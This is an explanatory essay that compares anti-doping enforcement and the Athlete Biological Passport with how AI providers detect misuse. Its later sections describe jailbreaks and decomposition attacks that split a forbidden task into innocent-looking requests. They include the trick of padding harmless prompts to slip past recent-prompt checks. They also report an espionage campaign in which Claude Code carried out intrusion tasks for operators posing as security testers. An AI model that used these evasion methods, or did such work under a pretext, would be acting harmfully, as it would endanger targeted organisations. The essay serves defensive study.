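# What anti-doping enforcement teaches about detecting misuse of AI models

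## How doping tests and misuse detectors work

Anti-doping programs try to find and punish athletes who use forbidden drugs or methods to improve their performance. More recently, companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) models have built systems to detect misuse, which means using a model for harm that its provider forbids, such as a cyberattack or weapons work. Both kinds of enforcement look for a few offenders in a large, mostly innocent population, and the offenders change their methods when detection improves. Sport has the longer record, with a common rulebook in force since 2004. No published study appears to compare the two fields, so any parallel between them has to be inferred from separate evidence about each.

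### Who makes the rules and who tests

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the rules. It was founded in 1999, and the sport movement and governments jointly make up and fund it, according to FIFA, football's world governing body. Its central text is the *World Anti-Doping Code* (2021), which sports federations, national agencies and event organisers must follow in their own regulations. A revised Code takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sport Integrity Australia, the country's anti-doping agency. The International Standards under the Code are also mandatory and cover technical matters such as laboratory analysis. Athletes accept these rules as a condition of taking part in sport, and WADA treats anti-doping proceedings as distinct from criminal and civil ones.

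WADA also publishes the Prohibited List, at least once a year. A substance or method can go on the List if it meets any two of three criteria: it enhances or could enhance performance, it poses an actual or potential health risk, or its use violates what WADA calls the spirit of sport. A substance can also be listed solely because it could hide the use of another banned one. An athlete cannot contest a charge by arguing that a listed drug does not work, because WADA's decision on the List is final. Some entries apply at all times, some only in competition and some only in particular sports, as UK Anti-Doping's *The 2026 Prohibited List* explains. WADA may also ban a whole category, such as anabolic agents, without naming every member, so a new drug can be banned before any laboratory knows it exists. Athletes who need a listed drug for medical reasons can apply for a therapeutic use exemption.

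A national agency can test athletes in its country, an international federation can test those in its sport, and the organiser of a major event can test those who enter it. Many of these bodies hand some or all of the work to the International Testing Agency (ITA), an independent body founded in 2018. For 2025, ITA (2026) counted 41,770 samples from 17,300 athletes and more than 80 partner organisations. An athlete under the Code may have to give a sample at any time and place. Those in a registered testing pool must also file their whereabouts so that testers can find them, and three missed tests or filing failures within twelve months are a violation even if every sample is clean.

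The choice of whom to test is open to abuse. In June 2026, a WADA working group recommended excluding the host country's anti-doping agency from selecting athletes for testing at major events and from handling the results. An independent body would do both, as one already does at the Olympic Games, according to Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026).

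Only laboratories that WADA has accredited or otherwise approved may produce the finding used to charge an athlete with having a prohibited substance in a sample. There were 30 accredited laboratories in February 2026, according to German Sport University Cologne's *Doping Control*. The American accreditation body A2LA says each must meet both the general international standard for testing laboratories and WADA's own standard, which adds rules on reporting and the chain of custody. Sport Integrity Australia explains that analysts never receive the athlete's name, only the identification number of the sampling kit.

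### From sample to hearing

An athlete's urine or blood sample is split into an A part for testing and a B part for confirmation. If the laboratory finds a prohibited substance in the A part, or signs that the athlete used a prohibited method, it reports an adverse analytical finding. This laboratory result does not by itself establish an anti-doping rule violation, which the authorities have to prove.

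WADA's *International Standard for Results Management* (2025), in the version that takes effect in January 2027, sets out what happens after a laboratory reports a finding. The organisation in charge of the case first checks whether the athlete has a therapeutic use exemption, whether an apparent lapse by the testers or the laboratory caused the result, and whether the substance entered the body by a permitted route, such as inhalation. If none of these explains the finding, the organisation has 21 days from receiving it to notify the athlete. The notice must tell the athlete of the right to have the B sample analysed, to attend its opening and to see the laboratory's documents. It must also invite an explanation.

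If the B sample does not confirm the A sample, the whole test counts as negative and leads to no charge, according to UK Anti-Doping's *Results Management*. Under the new WADA standard, however, the authorities may still use the A result as evidence for a separate charge of use. If the B sample does confirm the A sample, the athlete can accept the violation or go to a hearing. WADA's guideline is that the first decision should come within six months of notice, and international-level athletes can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

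Two features of the law make these cases easier to prove than most. The first is strict liability, which makes athletes responsible for whatever is in their bodies. The authorities do not have to show intent, negligence or knowledge, although the degree of fault affects the length of the ban. The second is the standard of proof a panel must apply, "comfortable satisfaction", which WADA places above the balance of probability and below proof beyond reasonable doubt.

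A positive test is only one way to establish a violation. The Code lists eleven kinds of violation, including tampering, trafficking and refusing to give a sample, and authorities may prove the facts by any reliable means, including testimony and documents. They may also use the Athlete Biological Passport, a record of one athlete's blood and urine markers over time. Agencies can also store samples that tested negative and retest them when methods improve. The United States Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) says its own process allows this for up to ten years.

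### What an AI provider sees

Most people who use a leading AI model use a hosted one, which runs on the provider's computers. Users send it text through an app or through a programming interface (API) that connects other software to it, so the provider's machines handle every prompt and response. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a guide for policymakers from the research organisation GovAI, contrasts this with models that users download and run themselves. Users can often disable the filters on these models by changing a few lines of code, and the developer has no reliable way to see what they do with the model afterwards. The counterpart in sport would be an athlete whom no agency has the authority to test.

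The provider of a hosted model can keep a log of prompts, responses and account data. This log holds far more information than a urine sample, including the user's own words and the order of the requests. It does not show what the user did with the answers, and often it does not show why the user asked. Someone repairing software and someone attacking it may ask the same question about the same flaw. A steroid in a sample is a violation regardless of the athlete's intent, but much of what a misuse detector flags is harmful only if the user has a harmful purpose.

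Detection happens at two points. The first is during the conversation, when automated systems called misuse classifiers score prompts and responses for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, runs several classifiers at once, each designed to detect a particular type of harm. Each classifier is a Claude model with special instructions or extra training. When one detects a likely attempt to write malware, for instance, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) without using too much computing power or obstructing too many harmless users, which limits how thorough any single check can be.

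The second point comes later, when the provider reviews its logs and can look across many conversations. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can expose an automated influence operation whose separate requests all look innocent. Its investigators also compare an account's activity with typical use and check their records against outside information, including posts on hacker forums. Such a review can lead the provider to close an account, but it cannot take back an answer the model has already given. It also depends on the logs still existing, and retention rules differ between providers and products.

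Microsoft publishes the steps of its enforcement process for Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models, and the process partly resembles a doping case. Classifiers assign each harmful prompt or response a severity. A second system scores the customer's pattern of use, giving weight to frequency, severity and signs of intent such as repeated jailbreak attempts (a jailbreak is one or more inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block). Another AI model may then review flagged material, and in some cases a Microsoft employee reviews it if the automated review's confidence is too low. Once the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. Customers with highly sensitive data can apply to exclude human review, though Microsoft acknowledges that this may make detection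 less accurate.

Doping enforcement and Microsoft's misuse detection differ in who makes the decisions. In doping cases, WADA writes the rules, another body collects the sample, a laboratory that does not know the athlete's name analyses it, and a panel hears the dispute. Microsoft fills all of these roles on its own service, and its published process has no hearing before an outside panel.

### How evasion gets ahead: the THG case

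In 2003, some elite American athletes were using a steroid that no laboratory could detect. According to USADA's timeline, an anonymous caller told the agency on 5 June that Victor Conte, of the California company Bay Area Laboratory Co-Operative (BALCO), was distributing an undetectable designer steroid, meaning one made to evade drug tests. A syringe arrived by overnight delivery the next day. The caller was a track coach, whom the University of Bristol identifies as Trevor Graham.

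USADA sent part of the contents to the Olympic laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), under the chemist Don Catlin. There were only a few drops of residue, according to the Daily Bruin's *Head of UCLA lab discovers previously untraceable steroid* (2003). In the week of 16 June the laboratory detected an unknown anabolic steroid, and by mid-July it had worked out the drug's molecular structure and named it tetrahydrogestrinone, or THG. USADA then asked an Australian laboratory to synthesise THG so that UCLA would have a reference sample to compare against. It also sought independent confirmation of the structure and sent some of the drug to a primate research centre to study its administration to animals.

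On 23 September, 110 days after the phone call, UCLA reported that five athletes had tested positive. The samples came from the national championships that June and from out-of-competition tests. The Daily Bruin reported that some of the athletes had already been cleared. By late October every accredited laboratory had the method and the reference material.

USADA said at the time that normal laboratory testing would not have detected THG. The laboratories had been looking for the drugs they knew about, and nothing in the case suggests they were careless. They lacked a description of THG, which they got because somebody close to the sport chose to talk. The tip also exposed a supplier. In May 2004 the sprinter Kelli White accepted a two-year suspension for her part in the BALCO affair without a positive test for THG. USADA calls this the first such case among athletes linked to the conspiracy.

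Evasion of AI safeguards follows a broadly similar course. Developers train classifiers on the jailbreaks they know or can anticipate, users find others, and the developers patch those. Clifford described this cycle in an earlier generation of models. Providers also try to obtain the equivalent of the syringe. Anthropic monitors the forums where attackers gather and runs a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses. THG required a chemist and a distributor, whereas people can pass a text jailbreak to one another for free, which probably favours the evader of AI safeguards. But a provider can update a classifier on its own servers without shipping reference material to laboratories around the world.

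This contest has no natural end for either side. In November, Carveth (2026) reported in *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* that WADA's president, Witold Bańka, has said doping can never be fully eliminated.

### Base rates and false alarms

A detector's sensitivity is the share of true cases it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. The probability that a flagged person is guilty depends on both, and also on the base rate, which is the share of offenders in the population tested.

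Suppose, for illustration, that 1 user in 10,000 is an offender and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among a million users, the results would be as follows.

| | Offenders | Innocent users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 users whom the classifier flags, 90 are offenders, or about 1 in 112. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

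*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Better sensitivity barely helps, since even a classifier that caught every offender would be right only once in 101 flags. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would make about 1 flag in 12 correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could flag no more than about 1 in 11,000 innocent users.

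The usual remedy is a second check. If the 10,089 flagged users were tested again with the same error rates, and the second test's mistakes were independent of the first's, 81 offenders and about 100 innocent users would remain flagged, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct. But independent checks are hard to get. The B sample is the same urine as the A sample, so testing it can catch a mistake in the first analysis, but it will also test positive if the athlete swallowed a contaminated supplement. Similarly, an AI reviewer that reads the same conversation as the first classifier may misread it in the same way.

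Doping laboratories find positives at a much higher rate than 1 in 10,000. They analysed 288,865 samples in 2023 and reported adverse findings in 0.80% of them, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. The rate varies a good deal with the population tested. Srivastava (2025), in *India tops world body's doping numbers again*, gives 3.6% for India's national agency in 2024 and 0.2% for China, where 43 of 24,214 samples were positive. The true rate of doping may be higher than these detection rates, since a THG user in early 2003, for example, would have tested negative.

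The Chinese figure limits how high the laboratories' error rate could have been. If nearly all of the athletes were clean, the laboratories wrongly flagged fewer than 2 in 1,000 clean samples, even if all 43 findings were mistakes. The 1% rate in the worked example would be poor for a doping laboratory. A misuse classifier has a harder task because it has to judge meaning and purpose from text, while a laboratory has to identify a molecule.

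Testers can also raise the base rate by choosing whom to test, and the ITA describes its work as increasingly targeted and led by intelligence. When a classifier scans all traffic, the base rate at the first stage is simply the share of offenders among all users. Microsoft's scoring of repeated behaviour is one way to recover some of the advantage of targeting, because customers who have tried several jailbreaks are a much smaller and more suspect group than customers with a single flagged prompt. With error rates like those in the example, a provider that closed accounts on one flag alone would remove about 111 innocent users for every offender.

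## The Athlete Biological Passport: judging athletes against their own record

Once laboratories knew the structure of THG, they had a foreign molecule to look for. Blood doping often leaves no such molecule. It raises the number of red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles, through drugs or transfusion. The best-known drug is a manufactured form of erythropoietin (EPO), the hormone that makes bone marrow produce red cells. Sottas, Robinson and colleagues (2011) explain in *The Athlete Biological Passport* that many newer drugs are so similar to the body's own proteins that a laboratory may be unable to tell the two apart. The body also clears these drugs quickly, and athletes had moved to small, frequent doses that left even less time to detect them. By 2011 more than 90 copies of EPO were available in countries with weak drug controls, and almost every new drug needed its own test.

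No direct test could catch athletes who stored their own blood and put it back before a race, according to Umhau, Robinson and colleagues (2011), in *Detection of autologous blood doping with adaptively evaluated biomarkers of doping*. A reference sample, which solved the THG case, would not help detect an athlete's own red cells. Direct tests for EPO do catch people, but they have limits. According to the 2026 review *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, kidney disease or hard exertion can produce atypical results, and laboratories cannot always get the reference materials they need for newer drugs.

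### Measuring the effect instead of the drug

Athletes blood-dope to change their blood, and the change can outlast the drug. Sottas and colleagues argue that testers who look for this change don't have to keep up with each new drug. Human physiology stays the same from one Olympic Games to the next, so a marker such as haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red cells, should respond to any drug that works by raising it, including drugs not yet invented.

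Sports federations first applied this idea with a single limit for everyone. The International Cycling Union (UCI) and the ski federation barred athletes from starting if their haematocrit, the share of blood volume that red cells take up, was above 50%. The cycling rule removed the leader of the 1999 Giro d'Italia just before the finish, as *Examining the Current and Future Scientific Field of Antidoping* recounts. But a common limit is unfair to people with naturally high values. *Athlete biological passport* (Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić, 2024) cites research in which about 10% of elite male rowers naturally had a haematocrit above 51%. A common limit also leaves room for doping, since an athlete with a low natural value could adjust the dose to stay just below it.

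The passport replaces a single limit for all athletes with a personal limit for each one. The UCI introduced it in 2008, and WADA published guidelines for all sports in 2009. It now has modules for blood, steroids and growth hormone.

The blood module relies mainly on haemoglobin concentration and on the percentage of reticulocytes, which are young red cells newly released from the bone marrow. These two markers move in a telling way. As the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) describes it in an award, a drug like EPO at first raises the share of reticulocytes, which can then fall as mature cells accumulate. After a transfusion the body may slow its own production, and that also lowers the share. The OFF-score combines the two markers in one number. Astolfi, Crettaz von Roten and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables*,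 give the formula as

OFF-score = Hb − 60 × √Ret%,

where Hb is haemoglobin in grams per litre and Ret% is the reticulocyte percentage. An athlete with a haemoglobin of 150 and 1% reticulocytes scores 90. If that athlete takes EPO for some weeks and stops, haemoglobin might be 165 and reticulocytes 0.49%, which gives a score of 123. During the injections, with haemoglobin at 152 and reticulocytes at 2.25%, the score would be only 62. Both unusually high and unusually low scores are therefore of interest. The module also includes the Abnormal Blood Profile Score, which combines seven blood measurements.

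The steroid module dates from 2014 and tracks testosterone, related steroids and the ratios between them in urine. The most familiar ratio is testosterone to epitestosterone (T/E). Epitestosterone is a related steroid that does not rise when an athlete takes testosterone. Olympic officials treated a ratio above 6 as a sign of doping from 1983, and WADA later used 4. Here too, a common limit worked against athletes with naturally high ratios and helped dopers with a gene variant that lowers the ratio. In a study that Dragčević and colleagues cite, 80% of Asian athletes and 6.9% of white athletes had this variant. BALCO, the laboratory behind THG, also sold a cream that mixed testosterone with epitestosterone to keep the ratio steady. The module now includes other ratios, and a laboratory can follow up an odd profile with a carbon isotope test, which distinguishes synthetic testosterone from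 the body's own.

The endocrine module tests for growth hormone by measuring two substances in blood that rise with it, insulin-like growth factor 1 (IGF-1) and a collagen fragment (P-III-NP). A formula combines them into a score that allows for age and sex. WADA scheduled the module's launch for the end of August 2023, together with steroid markers measured in blood. *Tracking Fairness* (Agon, 2026) describes all three modules as part of the current system.

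### How the limits become personal

The calculation behind the passport is called the adaptive model. Sottas, Baume and colleagues (2007) developed it for the T/E ratio in *Bayesian detection of abnormal values in longitudinal biomarkers*. The model is Bayesian, meaning it starts with an expectation (the prior) and revises it as data arrive. The prior comes from a population of athletes presumed clean, and it has to describe both how much people differ from one another and how much one person's readings vary from day to day. The method works because, for most of these markers, readings vary much more between people than within one person.

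Suppose, for illustration, that male athletes have a mean haemoglobin of 148 g/L, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 9 g/L between athletes and 5 g/L within one athlete. Before an athlete has given any samples, the expected range must allow for both sources of variation. The combined standard deviation is √(9² + 5²), or about 10.3 g/L, so 99% of readings from clean athletes should fall within 148 ± 2.58 × 10.3, or about 121 to 175 g/L.

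The athlete then gives four samples that average 142. Let *m* be the population mean, *b* and *w* the standard deviations between and within persons, *n* the number of samples and *x* their average. If *k* = *w*²/*b*², the best estimate of the athlete's own mean is

(*km* + *nx*) / (*k* + *n*),

and the 99% range for the next reading is that estimate plus or minus

2.58 × *w* × √(1 + 1/(*k* + *n*)).

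The limits move so fast because *k* here is 25/81, or about 0.31, which gives the whole population about as much weight as a third of one sample from the athlete.

| Earlier samples (average 142) | Estimate of athlete's mean | 99% range for next reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148.0 | 121 to 175 |
| 1 | 143.4 | 126 to 161 |
| 4 | 142.4 | 128 to 157 |
| 10 | 142.2 | 129 to 156 |

A reading of 160 would pass under the population limits, and under the personal limits after one sample, but after four samples it is outside the personal range. Personal limits also protect athletes whose readings are naturally high. If the four samples had averaged 165, the range would be about 149 to 178, and a reading of 176 would pass even though the population limit would flag it. Anthropic's investigators compare an account's activity with typical use, which is closer to applying the population limit.

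WADA's more elaborate model allows for sex, age, ethnicity, type of sport and altitude, and estimates from each athlete's results how much they vary. Sottas and colleagues show the passport of an elite cyclist whose haemoglobin limits narrowed from 124–172 to 121–150 over nine tests. Several of his readings were abnormal, and the authorities later convicted him of using a long-acting form of EPO.

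*Bayesian detection of abnormal hematological values to introduce a no-start rule* (Robinson, Sottas and colleagues, 2007) reports an early trial of how much personal limits improve detection. For two months, 16 healthy men received EPO three times a week, at 40 or 80 international units (IU) per kilogram of body weight, and 16 others received a placebo or nothing. With limits set to flag 1 clean sample in 100, population limits on haemoglobin caught 18 of the 178 samples from doped men (10%), while the adaptive model's personal limits caught 59 (33%). With limits set to flag 1 in 1,000, they caught 3 and 33 respectively. At the 1-in-100 setting, the adaptive model caught 67% when it used the seven-measurement blood score instead of haemoglobin. On 1,039 samples from people not on EPO, the model's false positive rate for haemoglobin was about 1%, as intended.

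The gain from using personal limits matters more in anti-doping than it would in a scan of all the users of an AI model, because offenders are more common among athletes. If one sample in ten came from a doped athlete, 53% of the flags from population limits would be correct, compared with 79% of the flags from personal limits.

The method is vulnerable at the start because it bases an athlete's limits on their own tests, even if they were doping at the time. If the man in the worked example had doped before all four of his early tests and averaged 155, his upper limit would be 169, and the reading of 160 would look normal. The first reading to attract attention might be a later drop to his true level.

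### From a flag to a charge

The software reports an atypical passport finding if haemoglobin or the OFF-score falls outside a range that should contain 99% of a clean athlete's readings. It can also flag a sequence of up to five recent values that is too erratic, even if each value is within its limits. The threshold for a sequence is stricter, at 1 in 1,000.

A flag alone cannot prove doping, because a 1% false-positive rate adds up over a career. If readings were independent and the limits exactly right, a clean athlete would have about a 10% chance of at least one flag on a given marker after ten samples, and about a 40% chance after fifty.

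When a profile is flagged, an athlete passport management unit, usually attached to a laboratory, sends it to an expert without the athlete's name. *Demystifying the Athlete Biological Passport* (Goldschmidt, 2024) lists the expert's four possible verdicts: normal, suspicious, likely doping or likely medical condition. If the verdict is likely doping, two more experts review the profile, and they may ask for the athlete's whereabouts and competition schedule. The athlete learns of the case and gets a chance to explain only if all three experts agree on likely doping. If all three still think doping is highly likely after considering the explanation, the authorities bring a charge, which they must prove to the usual standard of comfortable satisfaction.

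The management unit may also refer a profile that the software has not flagged. In its *Athlete Biological Passport Operating Guidelines* (2017), WADA told these units to send the experts some unremarkable passports from time to time. This keeps the experts from seeing only suspicious cases, which could make them too ready to find doping.

Many profiles never lead to a charge but are still useful. The agency can use an odd reading to decide whom to test next and which old samples deserve a more expensive analysis. Sottas and colleagues also proposed that athletes with abnormal values sit out competition until those values return to normal, whether the cause is doping or illness. This would allow a mild consequence when the evidence is too weak for a ban.

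### What the passport caught and what it missed

Between 2008 and 2021 the authorities charged about 500 athletes on passport data alone and issued more than 180 sanctions, according to figures Goldschmidt collects. He also reports that positive results from conventional EPO tests rose by 300% after the authorities introduced the passport. Better targeting of tests is a plausible reason, although laboratories were also improving their EPO tests in the same period.

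The evidence that athletes changed their behaviour comes from their blood values. Goldschmidt, citing 2010 work by the UCI's Zorzoli and Rossi, reports that cyclists' reticulocyte percentages fell sharply once the passport was in place. This fits a drop in heavy EPO use, but it does not establish that the cyclists stopped doping, because transfusions also lower reticulocytes and smaller doses produce smaller swings.

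*Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO* (Ashenden and colleagues, 2011) tested the smaller doses. Ten athletes received 20 to 30 IU of EPO per kilogram twice a week for eight weeks, between a third and a half of the weekly dose given to the lower-dosed group in the 2007 trial. The researchers measured the total amount of haemoglobin in each athlete's body, which requires the athlete to breathe a small, known amount of carbon monoxide. They also ran the ordinary blood counts through the passport software. Total haemoglobin rose by 10%, about as much as reinfusing two bags of blood would add, but the software flagged none of the ten athletes during the treatment.

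The review *Altitude and Erythropoietin* reports that a rise of 5% is enough to improve performance at sea level, so the missed benefit is large. In the worked example, a full 10% rise in the athlete's haemoglobin concentration, from 142 to 156, would have stayed just under his upper limit of 157, which suggests how such a rise can go undetected. Small doses can also disguise a transfusion, because they produce enough new reticulocytes to hide the drop in reticulocytes that follows it.

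The experiment was small, however, and the researchers took no samples after the injections stopped, when reticulocytes would be expected to fall. A real testing programme can also test athletes during that period. Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*, built passports from a trial with larger doses and found a sensitivity of 91.3%. One cyclist whom the passport missed had blood values that varied about as much as those of a cyclist on placebo. Heuberger and colleagues expected worse results in practice, because athletes may take smaller doses and testers do not know when the injections happen. Goldschmidt cites a 2023 study that describes athletes using under 10 IU per kilogram every day or two.

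Researchers have tried to close the gap with additional markers. *Validation of whole-blood transcriptome signature during microdose recombinant human erythropoietin (rHuEpo) administration* (2017) identified nine genes whose activity in blood changed during and after microdosing in 14 trained volunteers. One of the genes also responded to exercise, which limits its value for testing athletes. In a steroid trial reported in *Longitudinal Profiling of Endogenous Steroids in Blood* (Ponzetto, 2023), personal limits on blood markers flagged every woman while she was applying testosterone to her skin, but only 44% three days after the treatment.

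The established model examines one marker at a time, so it can miss an unusual combination of markers that each look normal alone. *A multivariate Bayesian learning approach for improved detection of doping in athletes* (Eleftheriou, Piper and colleagues, 2025) models the steroid markers jointly, including how they tend to move together. The model is trained only on samples classed as normal, because confirmed doping samples are scarce, and it flags any sample that does not fit as suspect. Flagged samples do not enter the athlete's baseline, which keeps one doped reading from widening the limits for the next.

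They tested it on 229 athletes: 100 with normal profiles, 100 with atypical samples but no proven offence, and 29 confirmed dopers. It detected doping better than the single-marker approach. But all 29 dopers had at least one sample outside the existing limits, and the normal group had never crossed them. Anyone who doped without crossing a limit would be in the normal group. The test therefore provides little evidence about dopers whom the passport misses.

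### When altitude and training look like doping

Training at altitude legally raises haemoglobin because thin air makes the body produce more EPO. Dragčević and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which the rise levelled off at 9.4 g/L after the equivalent of about 17 days at 2,500 metres. Haemoglobin returned to its earlier level within two weeks of descent. In the worked example, such a stay would raise the athlete's haemoglobin from 142 to about 151 g/L, and an ordinary upward fluctuation of 6 g/L would then trigger a flag.

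The model can allow for this if it is given data on where the athlete has been. Robinson and colleagues worked through the case of a male endurance athlete whose fourth test took place above 2,000 metres. Taking altitude into account raised his upper limit for that test from 175 to 189. It also lowered his final limit from 182 to 171, because the effect of altitude was no longer treated as natural variability. But the correction also gives dopers a reason to train at altitude. The physiologist Carsten Lundby, whom Goldschmidt quotes, has warned that a cheat could use altitude training to explain the effects of a transfusion.

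Changes in the volume of plasma, the liquid part of blood, are harder to correct for. Haemoglobin concentration falls when plasma volume rises and rises when it falls, even if the body's total haemoglobin stays the same. Heat, illness and hard training can change plasma volume. Astolfi and colleagues took monthly samples from ten elite male cyclists for a year and found lower haemoglobin after five days of heavy training. All the readings stayed within the cyclists' personal limits, which is reassuring, but ten people are too few to rule out an error rate of 1 in 100 athletes.

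*Yearly intrasubject variability of hematological biomarkers in elite athletes*, a study of 20 elite cross-country skiers and 20 moderately trained people, gives more reason for caution. The skiers' blood markers varied more over the year than the comparison group's. Correcting for plasma volume explained most of the atypical findings but created 19 new ones. A 2021 systematic review of the broader literature, *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport*, is more favorable and describes the passport's personal limits as rather robust.

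Some athletes dispute personal limits altogether. *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence*, a 2024 paper written in defence of a banned athlete, reports that only 2 of his 43 valid haemoglobin readings were outside his own limits, and that one of those followed a legal blood donation. No reading came near the population limits. That cannot clear him, because the passport exists to find changes that population limits miss. But with so few readings outside his own limits, the case depended on how the experts explained them.

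### The Halep case

Simona Halep, a former world number one in tennis, faced two doping charges after the 2022 US Open. The first followed a urine sample from 29 August that contained roxadustat, an anaemia drug that increases red-cell production. The International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA) later added the second, based on her passport, which held 51 valid blood samples from 2013 to 2023. The most important sample, taken on 22 September 2022, combined high haemoglobin with few reticulocytes, as one would expect after blood doping. A sample taken 15 days later looked entirely different.

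The software flagged her profile that December because of the sequence of her OFF-scores. The first expert judged it likely doping. The other two called it only suspicious, and one of them saw no evident doping scenario. The experts then received her competition schedule and further samples, and learned of the positive test. Anonymity was supposed to protect their review, but they could tell whose passport it was because her case had been in the news since October. By the end of January 2023, all three had settled on likely doping. They testified that the positive test had not influenced them, and the tribunal that first heard the case believed them.

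Halep argued that her values had always been within her own limits. The tribunal replied, correctly under the rules, that a sequence can be abnormal even if no single value is. It also gave almost no weight to a private blood test she had taken on 9 September, before an operation. The expert panel had objected that nobody could check the quality of a private test, and that athletes can choose which results to show and prepare for a test they know is coming. In September 2023 the tribunal upheld both charges and banned her for four years.

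CAS heard the case afresh and reached a different result. CAS (2024) said that the private test was relevant because of the surgery that followed it, and that the test results, together with Halep's public statements that she would not compete again that year, made the alleged doping less plausible. *How Simona Halep Won Big at CAS* (Rothenberg, 2024) reports that she had announced the end of her season on 15 September, a week before the disputed sample. An athlete with no matches ahead would have had little reason to dope, although a high reading could have been left over from doping for an earlier tournament. The panel was not comfortably satisfied that she had doped and dismissed the passport charge. It also accepted that the roxadustat came from a contaminated supplement and cut the ban to nine months.

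The two panels disagreed about how likely doping was to begin with and how well the innocent explanations fit. The adaptive model does not settle either question. To judge them, a panel needs to know about surgery, travel and competition plans, which blood tests do not show.

Halep had been provisionally suspended since 7 October 2022, so she had already missed 17 months of tennis when CAS set her ban at nine months in March 2024. The ITIA published the full reasons that October. In the same month, another panel found in *WA v Gemechu* (2024) that the distance runner Tsehay Gemechu had committed a doping violation, based on three blood samples from 2020 and 2022.

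## Linking a user's activity across sessions and accounts

The athlete biological passport combines the results from all of an athlete's samples in one record. Standard misuse classifiers judge each conversation separately, so a user can split a harmful task into small, innocent-looking requests across several conversations. Researchers call this a decomposition attack, and call a safeguard that considers a user's earlier requests a stateful defence.

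In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that worked this way. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to divide each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether stolen login details worked, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

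A reviewer who saw only one exchange would have seen what looked like a routine security test. The linked record showed simultaneous intrusions against many targets, at several operations per second. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them, but by then some of the break-ins had already succeeded.

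### The Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) measures how much decomposition attacks help an attacker and how well a stateful defence catches them. The attacker has a weak open model, which runs on their own computer and answers anything, and access to a strong hosted model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model breaks a forbidden question into innocent-looking ones, the strong model answers them, and the weak model works out the final answer from the replies. The defender can see everything a user asks under one account and tries to block attackers without disturbing other users.

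The attacker's gain is the misuse uplift,

Δ = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak),

where *r*(attack) is the share of harmful tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help and *r*(weak) is the share that the weak model completes alone.

Existing test questions could not measure this. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, for example, answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a set on hazardous knowledge, so an attacker had no need to disguise them. The team had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones. They kept a question only if several capable models agreed on the answer, safety-trained Claude models refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five attempts. About 1% of the candidates passed, which left 50 multiple-choice questions on biology. A smaller set had 15 on cybersecurity.

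Decomposition worked best against the models that refused most often. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly. The best of four jailbreak methods raised this to 18.7%, and the team's improved decomposition attack raised it to 50.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often, and ordinary jailbreaks worked slightly better against it than decomposition did. The gain from decomposition was smaller on the cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them.

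The gain can also shrink as open models improve. Qwen3-235B, a strong open model, scored 73% on the biology questions both with and without GPT-5's help. Other pairings of strong open and hosted models gained 10 to 47 percentage points, although some of the open models had lost points on their own by refusing questions.

To test detection, the team labeled sub-questions harmful if they came from the refused questions and harmless if they came from ordinary WMDP questions. One measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Llama Guard 3 8B, a small open classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on decomposed ones. Training it on a fifth of the examples raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

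The simplest stateful defence checks only a user's most recent prompts. An attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless prompts that the harmful ones are no longer among those checked. Brown and colleagues therefore scored every prompt, kept up to 30 of the most suspicious from the user's whole history, and ran a classifier on those together. With this buffer, the AUC for decomposition attacks rose from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard, and from 0.71 to 0.86 for the larger Llama 3 70B.

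The table gives the share of flags that were correct when the team set each detector to catch 90% of harmful cases.

| Harmful share of the attacker's prompts | Correct flags, judging single prompts | Correct flags, judging the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

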